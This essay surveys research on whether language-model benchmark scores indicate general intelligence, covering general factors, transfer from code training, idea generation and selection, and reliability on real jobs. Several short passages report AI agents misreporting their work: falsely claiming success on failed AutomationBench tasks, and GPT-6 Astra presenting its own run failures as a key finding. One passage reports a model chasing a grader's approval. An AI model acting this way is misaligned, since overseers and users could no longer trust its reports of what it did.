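| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks that models improved in step while every developer was training larger networks on more text, then diverged as developers began to specialise. This is plausible, but the last period has only four models, so a single unusual one could have produced the result. He accepts that this is too few for a test of statistical significance.

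His most surprising figure is a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. It is weak evidence that coding scores don't help predict general knowledge, because MMLU-Pro has scores only for recent models. Many of those probably got close to full marks on HumanEval, which leaves little variation to compare with their MMLU-Pro scores. Height is similarly a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. The comparison also includes only nine models, the ones with scores on all six of its benchmarks. In the main analysis, which covers a wider range of models, HumanEval scores correlate closely with scores on the original, easier MMLU.

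Krakauer also removed the general factor (the first component). Seven of the ten pairs of tests then had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24 over all ten, and he concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But most of this negative correlation is an artefact of the method. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the first component amounts to comparing each of a model's scores with that model's own average. The scores can't all be above their average, so the remaining correlations among K tests must average about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, even if improving at one skill never makes a model worse at another.

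After accounting for models' overall capability, scores on programming tests still correlate with those on school arithmetic (0.53), and scores on competition mathematics with those on graduate science (0.59). So unusual skill at short programs, relative to a model's overall capability, suggests that the model is also careful with routine steps, but not that it is good at difficult reasoning.

Studies of other samples have found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to changes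 in the population of models. If so, a general factor describes a particular set of models, and the next set may not have one of the same strength.

### Achievement or intelligence

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance. None of the tests involved programming. The best indicator of the general factor was a set of mathematics questions, mainly algebra and statistics.

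They decided not to call this factor general intelligence, partly because the tests were all verbal or mathematical, with nothing spatial. The other reason is that they distinguish intelligence, which involves solving novel problems, from achievement, which is expertise in material one has studied. Their example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that engineers had designed it to answer *Jeopardy!* questions, so its victory didn't show that it was intelligent.

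A general factor could reflect only achievement. If some developers give their models more and better study material in every subject, those models will do better in every subject, and the scores will correlate. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded the factor was achievement, but Ilić and Gignac left the question open, and it can't be settled from correlations alone. The distinction between achievement and intelligence is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire skill, and his unfamiliar games are a better way to investigate it than more exams.

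A general factor also measures models only relative to one another. If no model could count the chairs in a room, they would all score the same on a chair-counting test, and the test would not affect the analysis. The factor can therefore be very strong even if all the models have the same uneven abilities. An employer could use it to judge which of two models is probably better, but not whether either is good enough.

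### Epoch AI's index and what it leaves out

The research group Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a regularly updated score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The method assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. In the version set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, it should score about 88%. Software then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Researchers can use these values to compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models took the tests each of them took. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

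One number summarises the scores well because most benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If coding is typical, a coding benchmark predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark. Epoch warns that these correlations are inflated for benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates, an effect that Krakauer's trend adjustment was meant to remove.

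The remaining variation is smaller but directly relevant to code. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance, and a second is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on the second component if they work well as agents but are comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) recalculated the index for each subject and confirmed the pattern. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general score predicted, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

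Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claude is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models became exceptional at agentic coding but not at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, coding scores will predict other abilities least well for the models whose developers have worked hardest on coding. Correlations can't show which explanation is right, so researchers need to change how much code a model trains on and measure how its other abilities change.

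### Adding code to the training text

If training on code improves performance on unrelated tasks, code probably exercises abilities that those tasks also need, and a model's coding skill is evidence of wider ability. If it doesn't, each skill needs its own training. A developer could still make the model broad by training it on everything, but it would have few general abilities to apply to tasks outside its training. This limitation would not matter under a definition that only counts what a system can do, such as the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it would matter a great deal under Chollet's definition.

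Many researchers expected training on code to improve language models' reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons: code is logically consistent, builds complicated things from simple parts and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) recounts a suggestion from 2022 that code was part of why later versions of GPT-3 reasoned better. Early experiments seemed to support this. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion weights trained on text and code did better than a text-only model five times its size on reasoning tests, most of which had nothing to do with code.

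In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more tightly controlled experiment. They assembled about ten trillion tokens of text and trained models from scratch with and without code, keeping the total amount of text the same. They counted only programs as code, without comments or explanations, and kept material that mixes code with ordinary language, such as tutorials, in both versions of the training data.

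Training on code greatly improved programming, as expected, but the model trained on it scored on average 14.38% lower than the other model on mathematics (apparently as a proportion of the other model's score). It scored about the same on school arithmetic, 23% lower on a set of competition problems and 47% lower on olympiad problems. Its scores on two tests of everyday common sense were about 2% lower.

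The total amount of text was fixed, so removing code made room for more of everything else, including mathematics. If code had made up 20% of the text, for example, every other category would have grown by a quarter. Some of the advantage of the model without code presumably came from training on more mathematics, so the result doesn't show that code damages a model's mathematics. But code didn't make up for the mathematics it displaced, as it should have if it were exceptionally good practice for reasoning.

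Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found a benefit because they counted mixed material as code. One study had included web-page markup, which contains a lot of ordinary knowledge. To test what might help models, they trained a classifier to recognise the structure of code, used it to select mathematical texts with a similar structure, and substituted these for some of the other mathematics. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, and programming scores hardly changed. Models seem to benefit from reasoning set out step by step, which often accompanies code but doesn't depend on it. The selected texts were also unusually long, so structure may not fully explain the gain.

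*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code did worse on physical common sense and somewhat better on social and scientific reasoning. Several effects changed direction with model size, so these results may not hold for much larger models.

There is also evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from general text to code. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one source at a time from the training text of a small model. Removing general educational web pages did the most harm to all three abilities measured, which were knowledge, mathematics and code. Training on general text may therefore improve a model's coding more than training on code improves its general abilities.

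### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Researchers have also checked whether reinforcement learning on code improves anything besides code.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the models were trained on and fell 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained about 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a mathematics model gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere.

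These models had trained in different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that require knowledge and interpretation. Training on mathematics improved performance in code and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge questions did improve performance in mathematics and code. This is the best evidence for sceptics in the literature on transfer, because law and finance are the kind of desk work that people hope coding ability will extend to.

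In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 examples from one of six subjects. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects. They hardly improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables or predicting a program's output unless they trained on those tasks directly. The result for predicting a program's output is surprising, since most programmers would consider that skill part of knowing how to program.

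Their explanation is that models have already read much mathematics, code and science, and that reinforcement learning on almost any subject helps bring this knowledge out. They cite work in which even random rewards improved some models' mathematics, so a better mathematics score after training on code doesn't prove that the model learned anything useful from code. A convincing experiment would need a comparison group of models whose training taught them nothing.

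The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems, it scored up to 6.3 points higher on mathematics tests than a model trained on problems of mixed difficulty, but it scored lower on HumanEval, a coding test (73.1% against 82.3%).

The training method can matter as much as the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone. One version learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and another by reinforcement learning.

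| Average score (%) | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, including code | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0, but the four underlying scores average 51.0.) Imitation made the model much worse at ordinary tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, but reinforcement learning made it somewhat better at them.

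The 21-point gain in other reasoning probably overstates transfer. More than half of it comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The imitation version improved just as much on that test. Such a large jump after training only on mathematics suggests that the original model could often solve the problems but didn't give its answers in the required form. Without the planning test, the average gain is still substantial, at about 9.5 points, and includes a rise in coding from 29.7% to 40.6%.

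Answer format can also hide transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a model already trained to follow instructions improved on most other tests after reinforcement learning on code. A version without that earlier training did not, partly because it learned the rigid format of the coding examples and the scoring software then couldn't find its answers.

Some studies have found that training in one area improves performance in others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved performance in algebra by 21.8% and on a group of cognitive puzzles by 13.1%. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to solve mathematics problems with the help of code and then also did better in physics, biology, business and philosophy. The habit of using a tool while reasoning seems to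 have carried over to these subjects, which supports the argument that code is valuable mainly as a tool.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports theoretical bounds on performance, not measured scores. The bounds improved for nine of twelve combinations of training subject and test subject. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, and training on other subjects improved mathematics little or not at all.

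The experiments show that skills transfer between code, mathematics and science, but they show little sign of transfer from code to work that depends on interpretation or specialist knowledge. None of them used a model nearly as capable as Astra, and larger models may transfer more. But a developer can build a model with broad skills without relying on transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six subjects together worked about as well as training on each one alone, and sometimes better. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skill at code spread to everything else. If a model that excels at code is also good at law, that is probably because its developer trained it on law too.

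## Drafting and brainstorming, where no answer can be checked

Models get their best results on checkable tasks. Even after the transfer experiments, a sceptic can make a sharper objection, that if models excel only at these tasks, their abilities are narrower than they look. Software can score answers in code, mathematics and theoretical physics, which seem like very different subjects, but most desk work includes judgements that software can't score.

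Drafting and brainstorming are a good test of this complaint, because people constantly use models for both and neither has a correct answer to check against. The evidence is confusing unless we separate three abilities. Fluency is producing text that reads well. Originality is producing new ideas. Selection is telling which ideas are worth pursuing. People, too, can have one of these abilities without another, and many offices have someone who comes up with plenty of ideas but can't tell which are good.

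### Fluency

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes. Models and writers received the same detailed instructions and wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human passage and a model's passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 people with a college education.

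For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works.

| How often readers chose the model's passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

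(The paper emphasises odds ratios, which look more dramatic. It reports the 74% as 8.16, although 74 to 26 is less than three to one. The figures for instructions only are conversions of its odds ratios.)

When the models were given only instructions, trained writers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the models' writing (57%). The trained writers agreed with one another more, which gives some reason to trust their judgment. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 on quality and the general readers scored 0.08. The trained writers were evidently responding to something in the passages, whereas the general readers' result averages tastes that had little in common, though a publisher might still care more about what general readers prefer.

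Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, at a median cost of $81 per author. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the models' passages before fine-tuning and 3% after. So the models' problem was probably their cliché-heavy default style rather than an inability to write good sentences. The study is weaker evidence about writing as a whole, including the prize-winning book on Marcus and Brundage's list, because a 450-word passage doesn't need a plot and the fine-tuned model had another author's voice to imitate.

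### Originality, before and after somebody tries the idea

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also describes a blind study, involving more than 100 researchers in language technology, in which reviewers rated a model's written research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts'. The system that produced the model's ideas looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, discarded duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

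A novel proposal may still fail when somebody tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 ideas from experts and 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all taken from that study. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and allowed no substantial changes to the proposed method. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

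| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the experts' ideas did. They also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the model's ideas looked better than they were, and leaves open whether they were worse than the experts' ideas. (Researchers working on the model's ideas spent less time, 94 hours on average against 113, which may have cost them a little. Reviewers rated the quality of the code the same.)

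Reviewers' scores for the original proposals mostly correlated only weakly with the scores after execution. The model's ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to be less exciting once someone had carried them out.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so these numbers don't measure current ability. The experiment also shows that research ideas can be checked, though checking 43 of them took about 4,400 hours of expert labour. Some newer systems have software run the experiments and use the results to guide the search for better ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that this approach can beat the methods used for comparison. As such checks become easier, more tasks will join the checkable ones, where models are strong. For now this works best on narrow experiments, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively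 concludes that whole projects remain hard for agents.

### Many users, similar ideas

An idea can be new to the person who asked for it but similar to the ideas everyone else gets. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research that found relying on AI for creative writing makes the resulting work less varied as a whole. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* reports that in the blind study of research ideas, the model's ideas scored well for novelty individually but had limited diversity.

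A model can improve each user's work while making the group's work less varied. Suppose ten novelists each have a different plot that readers would rate 5 out of 10. A model helps each of them reach 6, but all ten new plots are variations on a single one. Every novelist has a better book, but a publisher who wanted ten different books is worse off.

Much of this probably happens because a language model gives the highest probabilities to typical continuations, so people who ask similar questions tend to get similar answers. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety further. When researchers rewarded a model for research ideas that did well in automated experiments, its attempts could become too much alike, a problem called "diversity collapse". Varying the prompt, such as by giving the model different papers to read first, helps somewhat because the model starts from different material.

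Sameness is weak evidence about intelligence. A brilliant consultant who advised every firm in an industry would also make them more alike. Sameness matters more for economic value, because an idea is often worth less to a business when all its competitors have it.

### Selection

A long list of ideas is useful only if someone can find the good one. Suppose a model produces 64 ideas, one of them excellent, and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament of six rounds. A judge who is right in 77% of comparisons has a 0.77⁶, or about 21%, chance of finding the excellent idea. One who is right in 60% has about a 5% chance, and picking at random would find it 1.6% of the time. When there are many ideas, modest differences in judgement therefore have a large effect on the chance of finding the best one.

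In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that one pair of experienced researchers would prefer the same AI safety research proposal as another pair 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, did so 60% of the time. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals written by an earlier Claude model. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only preferences about which the researchers felt strongly confident and where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

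Fable 5's 60% is not much better than guessing, since the margin of error is about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues give a range of about 41% to 60% for frontier models. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance, and a third scored below it. The benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the scores show no sign of improvement over a period in which models advanced very quickly in mathematics.

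The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% figure comes from experts who had discussed the proposals and felt sure of their views, on pairs selected for a clear difference. The models had no such discussion, and a researcher working alone might not do much better than Fable 5.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal can do that perfectly and still not be worth pursuing.

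A deeper problem with using TASTE to measure judgement is that its correct answers are experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals. Si and colleagues found that experts' opinions of a proposal are a poor guide to how the project turns out, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes be right. *TastyBench* instead asks models to predict which papers will gather citations fastest. Models did badly at that too, but the paper says citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

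Some apparent failures to select good ideas are partly due to the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model, rated nearly every proposal as sound, so it identified all of the sound ones but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak ones and still identified 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%, so the model could distinguish the proposals better than its first answers suggested.

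Newer models do much better when someone else has set the goal. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat a human expert baseline at designing experiments, on tasks with a measurable outcome. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions, a high standard that most political scientists would also fail to meet. Still, the gap between designing studies and choosing questions fits a distinction that frmsaul (2026) draws in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. Models can take over "number-go-up" tasks, where anyone can measure the result, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

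Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that on research tasks from Epoch AI's own work, models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias can't simply review its own drafts and keep the best.

Developers may be able to train selection directly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes Faraday, a fairly small model that the start-up Inherent trained to supervise larger models in scientific research, hoping it would develop taste. According to the newsletter, there are early signs that this is working. But it is hard to find a reward that a model can't earn just by impressing its grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, sees this problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pursuing high ratings from an AI grader but poor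 at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback on the model has been negative.

### New ideas that a proof can test

The best evidence against the sceptic comes from mathematics. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's Fable model had produced a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

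A proof checker can reject bad candidates, but when there are far too many to try, someone or something has to pick out promising ones first. In this case the model, or the people guiding it, must have done that well. So the checker doesn't explain the whole achievement, and models do more than generate ideas at random and leave the selection to software.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% correctly, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. It could search the literature and write scripts, but it could not have looked up the answers.

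A sceptic can reply that models learned this judgement from scored attempts in training, and that no comparable supply of scores exists for deciding which product to build. This is a good reply, but a sceptic who makes it can no longer claim that models have no judgement, only that judgement learned on checkable problems doesn't carry over to other kinds. TASTE and the political science comparison give some support to this narrower claim, although both measure models against experts whose own judgement is hard to verify.

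People also chose the problems. Mathematicians decided long ago that the Jacobian conjecture was worth settling, and a model that settles it has not shown that it could have recognised the problem's importance. Very few people can recognise important research problems either. Being unable to choose them would count against a model meant to replace a leading scientist, but it would not disqualify a model under definitions of general intelligence that use a typical or well-educated adult as the standard.

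## From doing tasks to doing a job

Few jobs require recognising an important open problem, but most require more than doing a list of tasks one at a time. A language model could do every task in an accounts clerk's job description and still be bad at the job, which also requires at least five other things: reliability, long unsupervised work, learning from experience, handling unclear goals and coordinating with other people. The clerk has to get hundreds of invoices right in a row, work for days without anyone checking on her, remember which supplier always leaves out the order number, work out what her manager meant by "sort out the March figures", and chase colleagues who haven't replied.

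In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a piece of work takes 100 steps, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 95% it is about 0.6%.

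This calculation assumes that every step matters, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If errors cluster, the success rate can be much higher. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect.

Correction probably makes more difference in practice, since people make mistakes at work all the time and catch most of them. If a model with a 1% error rate per step catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, the rate falls to about 0.1%. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error then rises from 37% to about 90%, even though it is no better at the work itself. In programming, tests provide this kind of check with little extra work. *Verify by Doing* (2026) tries to extend it to office work, using a loop that can check the records in an application, the conditions in a bank's policy, or the calculations in a finished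 spreadsheet.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors are distributed in practice. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are easy for people, but each had stumped at least one earlier model. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

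| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

(The last column is the first score raised to the 16th power.) The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. That is far better than they would have done if their errors were independent, because a model that gets a question wrong tends to get it wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell only from 97.8% to 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times. But a model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the next version.

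If a job consists of one task repeated exactly, an employer can tell from a short trial whether the model can do it. But asking again rarely corrects a wrong answer (with four tries, Astra's score rises only to 97.9%), and a model that handled one invoice can fail on the next if it is slightly different.

The human raters were less accurate than the best models on a single try. They got 90.8% of the benchmark's original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three in four people could answer. Each person answered one version of a question once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People might well score below 86% if they had to be right 16 times in a row. Employees rarely have to be that consistent, because they notice when something looks wrong, such as an odd total.

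### Tests on real and simulated work

The newest results, reported in EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), come from testing 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities changed and they had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. How serious that is depends on the kind of failure, since a model could fail a day by forgetting to file a report or by emailing it to the wrong client.

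Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In November, Hong found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. *Humanity's First Exam*, which uses easy questions, found the reverse order, with Astra much more consistent than Fable. So consistency on easy questions doesn't guarantee good work on hard ones, and an employer would need to test for both.

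An earlier round in October shows what these percentages mean. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The score is the percentage of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

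Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that satisfying 65% of the items doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because those items may be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Its report contained most of the expected sections, but the main conclusion was wrong. If an employee had submitted any of the work from the October round, it would have needed revision or been unacceptable.

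The finding that no model passed any task is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the researchers remove tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress than the pass rate.

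### Hard mathematics and routine office work

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests routine office work. Shepard and Salimans, of the software company Zapier, introduced AutomationBench in a 2026 paper of the same name. They built it around jobs that involve several programs at once, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar.

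Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. A simulated company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The database lists three customers with similar names. The exchange-rate sheet has an out-of-date entry above the current one, and the rule about which team to notify is in an email that the agent has to find. When the agent stops, software runs six checks on the records and messages, including that the wrong teams have received nothing. The agent fails the task if it fails any check. An agent with an independent 86% chance of passing each check would pass all six about 40% of the time, which is close to Astra's score.

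The two figures show that skill at very difficult reasoning doesn't guarantee skill at finding and applying a simple rule. They don't show that filing is harder for Astra than research mathematics, because the percentages have no common scale and the tasks differ in kind. A FrontierMath problem states what the solver needs to know and has one answer, whereas the agent at the simulated company has to discover what it needs to know and isn't told that a second Meridian exists.

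The agents often reported success on tasks they had failed. In one analysis, Zapier found that Claude Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. These are older models, but the result affects how much error correction can help. An agent that has declared a task finished won't go back and repair it, so a model's own checks may be least useful on the tasks it does badly.

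Scores on AutomationBench have risen quickly. In April 2026, Shepard and Salimans reported that the best models scored below 10%. The best scores on Zapier's leaderboard now range from 43% for human resources to 68% for marketing and operations. Software can score this office work, as it can score code, and Zapier points out that developers can use the share of checks passed as a reward in training. If that is why scores rose, routine office work may join coding among models' stronger skills, at least where the correct final records are known in advance.

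Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't mention that she would normally lose the exemption if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Anna hadn't asked about that, but a good accountant would have told her. Surge AI sells training and testing services to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the example is still convincing.

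These tests are harsher than a job in one respect. AutomationBench doesn't let the agent ask questions, whereas a new employee who found three Meridians could ask a colleague which one had signed. OpenAI reports that Astra can send its user a question, keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer, and wait before making consequential decisions. These abilities are a small part of coordination. A job can also require persuading a colleague to help or noticing that two departments are working from different plans, and a test with one agent and a set of records measures little of either.

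### Freelance projects and time horizons

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had already paid people to do. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's finished work with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good and a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The best agent had succeeded on 2.5% when the index appeared about eight months earlier.

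Better harnesses account for part of that sixfold rise. The scores are still low partly because many of the projects involve three-dimensional design, architecture, video or audio. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, so an index with so much visual work would be hard for models even if they were excellent at reports and spreadsheets. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5, and they would probably score above 15.8%.

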